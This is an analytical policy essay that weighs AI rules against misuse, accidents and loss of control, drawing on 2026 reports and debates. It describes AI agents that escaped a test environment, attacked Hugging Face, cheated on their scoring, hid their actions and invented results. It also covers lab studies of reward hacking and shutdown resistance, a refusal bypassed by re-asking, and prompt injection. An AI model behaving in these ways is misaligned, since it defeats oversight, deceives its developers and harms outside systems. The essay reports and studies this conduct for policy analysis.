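A developer that runs a model on its own computers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen conversations with classifiers and ban users who seem to be planning an attack. A law can require these safeguards and set tests for them. Rescorla considers them only modestly effective, because attackers keep finding ways round them. The safeguards are also less reliable when a request is ambiguous. For example, a request to find weaknesses in banking software could come from the bank's security engineer or from a thief.

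Customer checks help with this because the developer considers who is asking as well as what they ask for. A developer can require proof of identity and a reason before it unlocks sensitive skills, much as a bank does before it opens an account. A hospital's security team could then use a version of the model that searches for security weaknesses, while an anonymous user would get a version that refuses to. An attacker with a stolen identity or a job at the hospital could still pass the check.

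Restricted release goes further, because the developer gives a new model only to users it has chosen. This can give defenders a head start. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos and reported that the model found 271 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's code. Rescorla doubts that software makers without early access will do as well, because attackers with similar tools may find the same flaws before anyone can fix them. The value of a restricted release therefore depends on whom the developer chooses, and it could easily overlook a small water company or the volunteers who maintain a widely used program.

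All these measures depend on the developer keeping the model's weights (its trained parameters) secret. A thief who copied them could run the model without monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. A law that relies on restricted access should also require developers to protect the weights from hackers and dishonest employees.

The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of these controls when it publishes the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users with the weights can often undo a model's refusal training. They may not need to, since when DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

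### How much time do access limits buy?

If open-weight models can soon do what the best closed models do, limiting access to the closed ones only delays misuse. Researchers estimate this delay by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and comparing their release dates. Of the open-weight models AISI had tested by July 2026, the most capable at hacking was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It matched closed models from February 2026 on short hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated attacks. AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

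Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, includes a similar estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag in hacking in October 2026, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. For general ability, the group found an average lag of four months between January and May.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, shows why a single figure can mislead. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 and found that it completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 came out in July, only three to four months after AISI announced the first success by a closed model, but the best closed models in the comparison succeeded six or seven times out of ten. A model that works one time in ten may be enough for a criminal gang that can attack hundreds of companies, but probably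 not for a spy with a single target, so the gang has a shorter wait for an open-weight model that is good enough.

The lag could be longer than some tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on an online forum, concludes that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. This is less of a problem for AISI's estimate, because AISI used its own tasks.

Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable working estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. AISI announced the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026, so if the lag stays within that range, anyone will be able to download a model with similar skills by about July 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the sudden advances that closed models made in spring 2026, so the lag may fall outside that range.

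Defenders get less time than the full lag. Suppose the lag is four months, and the developer of a new closed model takes two months to choose trusted users and give them access. Those users then have two months to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. That is enough time to correct many software errors, but not to replace a hospital's old computers. AISI's figure also applies only to hacking, so a legislator should not assume that limits on a model's biological skills would last equally long.

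A government that relies on this delay needs to watch the open-weight models that could end it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary scheme to review certain closed models for cyber risk apparently leaves out open ones. Whether governments should restrict open-weight models or put more effort into defence is a separate dispute.

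### Controlling materials and strengthening defences

Rescorla thinks restrictions on open-weight models would do little to stop illicit use, because capable ones are already widely available. He concludes that defences against AI-aided chemical and biological attacks will have to be mostly physical. Governments can restrict dangerous ingredients, watch for people trying to obtain them, and look for suspicious orders at companies that make biological material.

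DNA synthesis is an obvious place for such a check. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies. A law can require these companies to compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and to identify the customer. The check works regardless of which AI model, if any, the attacker used. It fails if the attacker finds a supplier in a country that does not require it. Rescorla also points out that AI could help design a new variant of a toxin or pathogen that avoids the controls on what commercial laboratories will make.

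A hacker does not need to buy anything so unusual, so a government has to concentrate on protecting the targets. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC urged organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet, fix vulnerabilities within hours, keep tested backups and take offline any old equipment they cannot update. Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, acknowledged that none of this advice was new (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). If organisations have heard it for years without acting, they may need money or a legal duty. Rescorla would start with hospitals, transport, power and water, and with widely used open-source software, whose maintainers often have very small budgets.

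A security fix can help attackers if it reaches users too slowly. Mozilla publishes some fixes in Firefox's source code before users receive the update, and anyone who reads a fix can work out what was wrong. Epoch AI lists a finding that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A rule that made companies publish fixes sooner could therefore make their users less safe unless it also made the updates arrive sooner.

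### Why accident rules depend on the setting

Several parties can cause an accident. The developer may train the model badly, the deployer (the business or public body that puts it into use) may choose the wrong task for it, or a user may give it a confusing instruction. The same model can also cause different harms in different places.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that general-purpose models are poor targets for regulation because their dangers depend on how they are used. One model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help programmers. The stories might contain unsuitable material, the legal documents might include invented facts or leak a client's secrets, and the programs might have security flaws. A computing threshold like the one in SB 1047 is a poor guide to these harms, so Wang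 and colleagues would regulate particular uses and their effects.

The evidence on accidents in 2026 leaves little doubt that AI systems fail, but it gives no general failure rate. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems can answer expert science questions but still have trouble counting the objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors in a long task. Rescorla notes that a model may answer the same question differently each time, so good behaviour in a test does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards. The harm a failure causes depends on the work and on whether anyone checks it. A legislator who wants to know where accidents will be worst needs records from hospitals, banks and employers as well as test scores from developers.

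### Testing before use

A hospital might want to use a general-purpose model to read patients' notes and warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations. With an older AI system built only for that task, the developer could set aside some records with known outcomes and count how often the system got them right. Wang and colleagues explain that this works because the task is clear and the inputs are limited. A general-purpose model has no single task, so developers test it for broad abilities such as reasoning, which may have little to do with how well it spots dangerous drug combinations.

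The hospital can make the task specific again by testing the model on its own records. It might take 1,000 past patients whose medication problems its doctors already know about and count how many of those problems the model fails to flag. The developer cannot easily run this test, because it does not have the records or know how the doctors will use the warnings. A law that requires testing for a particular use therefore has to place much of the duty on the deployer.

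Even if the model made no dangerous errors in such a test of 1,000 cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A hospital that treats 100,000 patients a year could then see up to about 300 dangerous errors annually. This calculation assumes that future patients will resemble past ones and that the model will behave as it did in the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which weakens the second assumption.

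### Standards, liability and reporting

Technical standards specify for deployers what adequate testing involves, who should check the model's output and what records to keep. These standards have to suit the technology. Wang and colleagues criticise a New Mexico bill, HB 60, that would require developers to disclose the sources of their datasets and the factors in the data that led to an output. This is feasible for a credit-scoring system with a short list of inputs but would be hard for a general-purpose language model.

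Standards for AI agents are still at an early stage, and Rescorla expects it to take years to reach an acceptable level of safety. The current advice is to assume the agent will misbehave and limit what it can do. The hospital could let its agent warn a doctor about a prescription without letting it change one. The same limit helps against an attacker who hides instructions in a document the agent reads (prompt injection). A rule meant to prevent accidents can therefore prevent some misuse too, because in both cases the hospital decides how much the agent can do.

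Liability gives companies a reason to be careful about dangers that nobody wrote into a standard. If the hospital's system misses a fatal combination of drugs, the patient's family can sue, which encourages the hospital to check the system beforehand. But one company may have trained the model, another adapted it for medicine, and a third built the software around it. Wang and colleagues warn that this long chain makes responsibility harder to assign. If the hospital always pays, the developer has less reason to fix a faulty model, and if the developer always pays, the hospital has less reason to supervise it. Liability is a weaker tool against misuse, because a criminal may be impossible to find and no AI company could pay for the damage of a pandemic.

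Incident reporting helps deployers learn from failures that their own tests missed. If hundreds of hospitals use the same model, a mistake in one of them may soon happen in the others. Reports should therefore reach the developer as well as the regulator, because the developer can correct the model for everyone. This is also a reason for accident law to cover the developer, even if most duties fall on deployers. Reporting fails if doctors do not realise that the AI contributed to an error, or keep quiet because they fear punishment.

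### Who should supervise?

Regulators that already oversee an industry have an advantage in enforcing these duties. A health regulator knows which drug errors kill people, and a financial regulator knows how lenders discriminate. Wang and colleagues point out that American regulators had been applying sector rules to AI in employment, credit, housing and public benefits for years before ChatGPT. But existing regulators may lack technical staff, and some products have no obvious regulator. A companionship chatbot, for example, might affect its users' mental health even if its maker does not sell it as a medical product.

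The case for regulating the use of AI is weaker when the main danger is misuse. A hospital will probably obey a rule about how to use a model, but a terrorist will not, and mass murder is already illegal. The useful rules therefore bind the last law-abiding party who can interrupt the attack. With a closed model, this may be the developer, but with an open-weight model it is more likely to be a DNA supplier or the organisation under attack. Wang and colleagues would allow such rules, because they also recommend regulating the whole chain of events that leads to a harm, including the parts that do not involve AI.

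| | Misuse | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm? | An attacker | A developer, deployer or user who makes a mistake |
| When can a rule act? | Before the attacker gets the model or materials, or at the target | Before and during use, and after a failure |
| What evidence exists in 2026? | An inconclusive biology trial; strong hacking results on simulated networks | Clear signs of unreliability, but failure rates that depend on the setting |
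| Which rules fit? | Safeguards, customer checks, restricted release, protection of weights, DNA screening, stronger defences | Testing for each use, standards, liability, incident reporting, sector regulation |
| Who has to comply? | Developers, suppliers and likely targets | Mainly deployers, with developers correcting shared faults |
| How do the rules fail? | Open-weight models catch up, thieves copy weights, suppliers abroad skip checks, defenders act too slowly | Tests miss rare errors, responsibility is unclear, failures go unreported, some products have no regulator |

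## Which rules follow if the main danger is loss of control?

Rules against misuse and accidents mostly depend on an AI system staying on its developer's computers and stopping when somebody switches it off. People who fear loss of control doubt that it will do either, so they want rules that bind developers while they are still training and testing a model, before customers or criminals can use it.

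### Capability, tendency and setting

An AI system needs three things to escape human control. It needs a capability, such as enough hacking skill to copy itself onto outside computers. It also needs a propensity, meaning a tendency to use that capability against its operators' wishes. Finally, it needs a setting that gives it the chance, such as one with an internet connection, an exposed password and no monitoring. A rule that reliably removes any one of these prevents the escape.

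Newcomers often find the tendency hardest to believe in, since no company wants a system that disobeys it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes ways it could arise anyway. Training rewards a model for scoring well, so the model may learn to cheat to raise its score (reward hacking). A system pursuing almost any goal will also get further if it keeps running and gathers resources, so it may resist a shutdown because that would stop it from finishing.

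That is the active kind of loss of control. In the passive kind, people come to depend on an AI system that doesn't resist them. Suppose an electricity company lets an AI system balance its grid, finds that the system does better than the engineers, and stops training new ones. Years later the company could still switch the system off, but nobody would know how to run the grid without it. Competition makes this hard to avoid, because a company that keeps its engineers has higher costs than its rivals. A law could make such companies keep trained staff and practice working without the system. Like most accident rules, this law would apply to deployers. Inspecting the developer's training methods would do little to help. The best-known proposals of 2026 deal with the active kind.

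### Why release is too late

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on the tests, and that the attack became part of their research into how to fool the automated scoring. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* reports that 688 agents joined the attack. The agents had been breaking into other systems for two months without anyone realising, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

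These agents were being tested, so a law that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered what they did. The breach was not the only case. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped their test environments, and others invented results or tried to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count does not show how often agents misbehave, but the incidents show that they can do so before the public has access to them.

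Restricted release is one of the main rules against misuse, but it keeps a powerful model inside the company, where people who fear loss of control expect the trouble to start. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that when the industry debated slowing down in September 2026, Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. His suggestion would keep a dangerous model away from a ransomware gang but leave the company's own agents running.

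The changing proposals of Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, follow the same logic. Amodei (2023) told the US Senate that long-term risks were too abstract and distant to tackle directly, and that it might be best to practise on nearer ones. By June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside tests for several dangers, including loss of control. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that he modelled this on the inspection of aircraft before they enter service. Unlike an aircraft still being designed, however, an AI system can do harm while it is being tested, as OpenAI's agents did.

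In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written after the breach, Amodei (2026) turned to what happens inside companies. His two reasons for slowing down were the breach and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, so that progress could outrun people's ability to understand the results. His essay also links to "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter on the same theme.

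### Rules inside the company

The most direct response is to regulate training and internal use. A law could make developers notify a regulator before a large training run, keep records of what their agents do, and report any agent that leaves its test environment. The difficulty is reading the records, and a regulator would face the same problem as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research carried out the investigation and had to deal with more than 70,000 messages between the agents. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying but, Mother Jones reports, were not confident that they would have noticed. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three, called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' reasoning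 often swayed it.

Requiring safety cases shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Before going ahead, the developer has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required this of offshore oil operators for decades. For loss of control, a developer could argue that its model is unable to escape, that it would not try to, or that the safeguards would stop it.

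Each argument has a weakness. A model may be unable to escape, but its next version may be able to. Claims about a model's tendencies rely on tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Safeguards can be tested by attacking them, but OpenAI also had safeguards in July. Companies may also comply in bad faith. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that a law could describe a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. He says that Anthropic has already written one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept another as its real policy.

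Embedded evaluators would make such gaming harder. These outsiders work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, as bank supervisors sometimes do, and check whether it follows its own safety practices. Bringing them in is the first step of Amodei's plan, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do it. By October 2026, six METR employees had offices, computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. It also keeps the design of its models off limits.

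The main weakness is that the company chooses its own evaluators and decides what they see. OpenAI limited METR's July inquiry to the week of the attack, although the agents had been active for two months. Another weakness is the small number of evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and points out that large banks get teams of examiners. The comparison is fair, although Krell's industry sells audits. A law could have a regulator appoint the evaluators and charge the company for them, which would deal with the first weakness and perhaps the second.

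If everything else fails, someone has to be able to switch the system off. Two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would together create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. A shutdown rule is less burdensome than slowing research, and companies would have to work out in advance who may give the order and how quickly they can carry it out. But it only works if somebody notices the problem while every copy is still on computers the company controls, and at OpenAI nobody noticed for two months. A switch is also of little use against passive loss of control, since the electricity company in the example has one but could not accept the consequences of using it.

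### Slowing down together

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm it. He thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Now, he argues, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement, while still calling a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

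A slowdown is the only one of these measures that gives safety research more time, but it is also the easiest to undermine. A company that slows down alone loses customers to one that doesn't. Amodei's second step is therefore for companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits, and he concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government help. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The leading companies' interests also give reason for suspicion, because a limit on everyone would protect whoever is ahead.

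American companies also may not have a year or two to spare. If open-weight models are only months behind, as AISI estimates for hacking, other developers could catch up during the slowdown. But that estimate may understate how much time American companies have. Following a leader is easier than pushing ahead, so the followers might slow down too, and thezvi thinks the American lead is longer when measured by the ability to advance the frontier.

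The third step is an agreement with China and other authoritarian states, and it would need a way to verify that everyone complied. Officials can count advanced chips and watch data centres from outside, but they cannot tell from this whether the chips are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. To find out, inspectors would need the kind of information that companies guard most closely. If Anthropic will not show METR how its models are designed, it is hard to imagine the company showing a Chinese inspector, or a Chinese company showing an American one.

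China would also have to want the agreement. Amodei combines his offer of cooperation with support for tighter limits on chip exports to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. The United States and China have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It may build some trust, but reports made after an accident don't show either government whether the other is respecting a limit.

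### What the laboratory studies found

These rules would cost a great deal, so the strength of the evidence matters. In October 2026 Uuk and colleagues published a review of 19 studies covering eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result was likely to hold outside the laboratory. Three team members scored every study separately and settled most disagreements by majority vote.

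| Property | What it means | Assessments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without supervision | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that fits the training but not the real task | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
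| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how people score it | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to reach a goal | 7 | Weakly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" means that the evidence points towards the property but has serious flaws, not that the property is unlikely. In one of the reward-hacking studies, researchers trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some of the models then rewrote the code that scored them, without being taught to. This happened in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, but further training did not get rid of it. A study of self-preservation put 16 models in invented crises where they faced shutdown, and some took harmful action to avoid it. But the study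 made harm the only way to keep pursuing the assigned goal, so the models may just have been solving the puzzle they were given.

The verdicts depend a good deal on how strict the scorers are. With stricter scoring, all six "weakly plausible" properties except strategic deception become speculative. With more lenient scoring, agency and strategic deception become "highly plausible", and the verdict on situational awareness is reversed. The first two authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause, so they had little reason to understate the danger. They also preferred influential studies, which probably biased the selection towards striking results.

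Uuk and colleagues suggest that regulators should not demand the same standard of evidence for every danger, because loss of control has a more complicated chain of causes than most dangers and will look poorly supported even if it is just as serious. This is reasonable for rules that gather information. But regulators could use the same argument to excuse almost any weakness in the evidence for a rule that holds back a whole industry, since a false theory with many steps would also look poorly supported.

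### Does the review count the 2026 incidents?

The review does not cover the Hugging Face breach. Its search for studies ended in August 2025, and the models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. Even an updated version might leave the breach out, because the review excluded most blog posts and studies of a single model, and METR's investigation was a blog post about one company's agents.

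The breach is nevertheless strong evidence of how a model behaves in the real world, which is where the studies are weakest. No study in the review scored well on whether its results would hold there, and Uuk and colleagues doubt that responsible researchers could ever test the most dangerous properties realistically. Nobody can deliberately let a model loose on a real company to see what it does, but OpenAI let one loose by mistake.

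The incident fits some of the verdicts better than others. The agents planned and acted for days without supervision, tried to cheat the scoring, and often hid what they were doing, which adds to the evidence for agency, reward hacking and strategic deception. Newsbeast reports that many of them wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their test but joined it anyway. This casts doubt on the verdict against situational awareness, at least for newer models. Some agents, however, gave up their own chances of success to help the group, so they poorly fit the simple picture of a machine that puts its own survival first.

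An incident is also weaker evidence about causes than an experiment, because nobody varied the conditions one at a time. The breach was not a loss of control by the usual definition, since people regained control without extreme losses. Amodei himself accepts that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

### One breach, three readings

The breach can be seen as a security lapse, since the agents got out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed. This view supports security standards for test environments, much like those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. OpenAI itself plans to strengthen its security and its response to incidents. But the researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

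Others see the breach as an accident. METR found that OpenAI had mistakenly given an impossible task to the agents that began communicating with one another. Unable to succeed honestly, the agents looked for ways to cheat. If that explains the breach, developers need better-designed tests, duties to report failures and a way to share the lessons, as hospitals and banks do for accidents. But OpenAI's agents also cheated on tests unrelated to hacking, including one about a protein database and another about a spreadsheet. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies what AI agents can do and why, took this as a hint that the behaviour has a deeper cause, and compared it to a pupil copying in every subject.

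Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, sees the breach as an early sign of loss of control. She wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a swarm with the same tendencies and greater skill could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People who share this view have a reason to support embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement and a slowdown. But their case rests on a forecast that the breach cannot confirm. Cotra was describing an impression, Amodei gave no calculation for his timeline, and experts still disagree widely about how likely such a disaster is.

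The choice of rule depends on whether the year's hacks came from an uncontrollable technology or from ordinary negligence. Alberto considers the cause irrelevant to his argument because the danger is real either way, and that may be true of the politics. But if negligence explains the breach, slowing the whole industry would punish careful companies for one company's mistake. If the agents' tendencies explain it, a law that only requires stronger containment will fail once the agents are good enough at getting past it.

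Experiments could settle some of this disagreement. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and examine their training data. The researchers could put the same agents in a sealed copy of the environment and give them tasks that can be solved honestly. If the agents stopped looking for a way out, that would support the accident reading. If they kept looking, the impossible task would be a much less plausible explanation, and the researchers could search the training for the cause of the behavior.

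## When does disagreement about the danger change the choice of rule?

Legislators sometimes have to vote before anyone has run the experiments needed to identify the most serious danger. Disagreement about the dangers affects their vote only if it leads them to prefer different rules. Whether it does depends on how likely they think each danger is and how much good or harm each rule would do if they are wrong.

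### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a legislature has time to pass only one AI law this year. It could limit who has access to powerful models, require testing before each use, oversee developers while they train new models, or make companies report incidents. For simplicity, assume that only one danger is real and that nobody knows which. The table gives each law's net benefit in points (the harm it would prevent minus its costs).

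| Law | If the danger is misuse | If it is accidents | If it is loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | 60 | 10 | 5 |
| Testing | 15 | 50 | 10 |
| Training oversight | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Incident reporting | 30 | 30 | 30 |

A legislator can compare the laws by multiplying each benefit by the probability of that danger and adding the results:

expected benefit = P(misuse) × benefit against misuse + P(accident) × benefit against accidents + P(loss of control) × benefit against loss of control

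Ruth, Omar and Ingrid all give accidents a probability of 0.2. Ruth worries mostly about terrorists, so she gives misuse 0.7 and loss of control 0.1. Omar worries mostly about loss of control and reverses those two numbers. Ingrid can't decide between misuse and loss of control, so she gives each 0.4. With Ruth's probabilities, access limits are worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 44.5 points.

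| Law | Ruth | Omar | Ingrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | **44.5** | 11.5 | 28 |
| Testing | 21.5 | 18.5 | 20 |
| Training oversight | 16 | **52** | **34** |
| Incident reporting | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Ruth picks access limits, and Omar picks training oversight. Both rank incident reporting second, which makes it the obvious compromise. By their own estimates, though, Ruth would give up 14.5 points by accepting it, and Omar would give up 22.

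Some disagreements about the danger don't change which rule a legislator should prefer. If the probability of accidents is held at 0.2, she should prefer access limits to training oversight once she puts the probability of misuse above about 0.45. A legislator who puts it at 0.5 therefore votes the same way as Ruth, who puts it at 0.7, and differently from Ingrid, who puts it at 0.4, even though her estimate is much closer to Ingrid's. A committee arguing about probabilities could save time by checking whether its members' estimates fall on opposite sides of such a threshold.

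### What would it be worth to know?

Suppose Ingrid could find out which danger was real before she voted. She would then choose the best law for that danger and get 60 points with probability 0.4, 50 with probability 0.2 and 70 with probability 0.4, or 62 on average. Without that knowledge, she expects 34. The 28-point difference is the value of information, the amount her expected result improves if she resolves the uncertainty before voting.

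Those 28 points are the most any study could be worth to Ingrid, because real studies take time and leave some doubt. But a partial answer can be worth most of that. If a study showed only whether loss of control was the real danger, she could choose training oversight if it was and access limits if it was not. She would then expect 54 points, which makes that partial answer worth 20 of the 28.

Ruth and Omar have less to gain from full information, which is worth 14.5 points to Ruth and 13 to Omar, because each expects it to confirm what they already believe. This may be one reason people who have taken a side put less effort into settling their argument than an undecided outsider would like. If incident reporting were worth 75 points against every danger, the information would be worth nothing to anyone, because no answer could change the vote.

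### When the wrong rule does harm

So far, the worst a law can do is achieve little. Suppose instead that training oversight does 20 points of harm if the danger turns out to be misuse or accidents, perhaps because it drives small developers out of business and leaves every hospital dependent on the same faulty model. It is still worth 70 points if the danger is loss of control.

Omar still wants the law, which he values at 43 points. Its value to Ingrid falls from 34 to 16, and she switches to incident reporting. Its value to Ruth falls from 16 to −11, so she now has a reason to block the law, where before she only ranked it last.

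The possible harm also means that a cautious law, incident reporting, can be the best choice. In the original version, with accidents at 0.2, it was never the best law, however people divided the rest between misuse and loss of control. Now it is best for anyone who puts misuse between about 0.24 and 0.44. The value to Ingrid of knowing the truth also rises from 28 points to 32.

Legislatures can usually pass more than one rule. If the benefits add up and no rule does harm, Ruth, Omar and Ingrid should all vote for all four and would disagree only about the order. If they have enough inspectors for only two, all three would include incident reporting but disagree about the second rule. If training oversight can do harm, Ruth would keep it out of any package. Ingrid wouldn't choose it on its own, but she would add it to a package because it is still worth 16 points to her.

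The benefits of different rules rarely add up neatly. Strict access limits, for example, would leave fewer outsiders able to find and report faults, so incident reporting would achieve less. But serious conflict is probably most likely when people think another camp's rule is worse than no rule at all, because they will try to stop it. If they merely think the rule is a low priority, they can trade votes with that camp.

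### Can anyone supply the probabilities?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this way of choosing. A trustworthy probability, they write, needs either a record of similar events, such as car insurers have, or an exact model, such as the rules of poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so forecasters offer personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor think a policy's benefits are no easier to estimate, because people can't be sure whether it will help or do damage.

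They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements soon settled the matter. No measurements could settle the chance of a nuclear war in this way, so they don't call that risk speculative.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass humans. The group considers the distinction incoherent, because two groups of skilled forecasters have also given estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differ by a factor of ten. It recalls that in early 2020 some commentators thought a global COVID pandemic too speculative to worry about, since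 it depended on unproven assumptions. The group admits that other scares came to nothing, but argues that people who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as if they were certain of being safe.

This is a good argument against ignoring the danger, but it doesn't produce a number. Sometimes a legislator needs only a rough one. In the example, she only needs to know whether her estimate is above or below 0.45. But if honest estimates of the probability of loss of control range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, they will fall on both sides of almost any switching point.

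*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) warns that people who can't agree on their assumptions end up in gridlock or with confident plans that fail when events don't go as expected. It proposes Robust Decision Making, a method that looks for policies that work reasonably well across many futures. One way to apply the idea is to calculate regret, which is how much worse the chosen law performs than the best law for the danger that turns out to be real. In the original example, the largest possible regret is 65 points for access limits, 60 for testing, 50 for training oversight and 40 for incident reporting. This makes incident reporting the safest choice, and the calculation doesn't require estimating how likely each danger is.

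But a method that ignores probabilities gives a one-in-a-million danger the same weight as a likely one. A sceptic could fairly object that whoever chooses which dangers go into the table largely determines the result. The regrets also depend on the benefit figures, which Narayanan and Kapoor distrust too.

### Normal technology or superintelligence?

The harmful version of the example resembles a real dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, while people and organisations stay in control. In that future the most important dangers are structural ones, such as inequality, mass surveillance, job losses, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power in a few companies.

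They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would make these dangers much worse. Such measures centralize control of AI so that a government has only a few developers to watch. Protecting people from one another's use of AI requires spreading power more widely, which often means making capable AI easier to get. They conclude that compromise is "unlikely to work" where the remedies conflict.

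They also object on principle that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this principle, along with self-interest, explains the opposition to California's SB 1047, which many scholars saw as a restriction based on a threat they had no reason to believe in. The AI Futures Project replies that the same standard would rule out measures the two men favour, because reasonable people also dispute whether AI entrenches discrimination. The reply has some force, though licensing developers restricts freedom in a way that funding research into discrimination does not.

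Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead of drastic measures, which means strengthening society's defences so that a dangerous capability does less harm. They think most resilience measures, including protection for the free press, technical expertise in government, early-warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers, would help however AI develops. They are less sure about promoting open-weight models, spreading AI widely for defence and having several competing regulators, which would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would go ahead with these cautiously and prepare to change course.

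The AI Futures Project thinks that AI systems will start improving themselves within two to ten years, and that ordinary defences will then fail. It cites a computer security joke that a good password stops everyone except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which nothing can stop. Spam filters and security updates work because most attackers have limited skill and resources. If a system can plan better than its defenders, the group would rather make sure it has no goals that would lead it to attack than rely on such defences. It doesn't think more AI for defenders would necessarily help either, because if the defending AI is also misaligned, the two systems might make a deal with each other.

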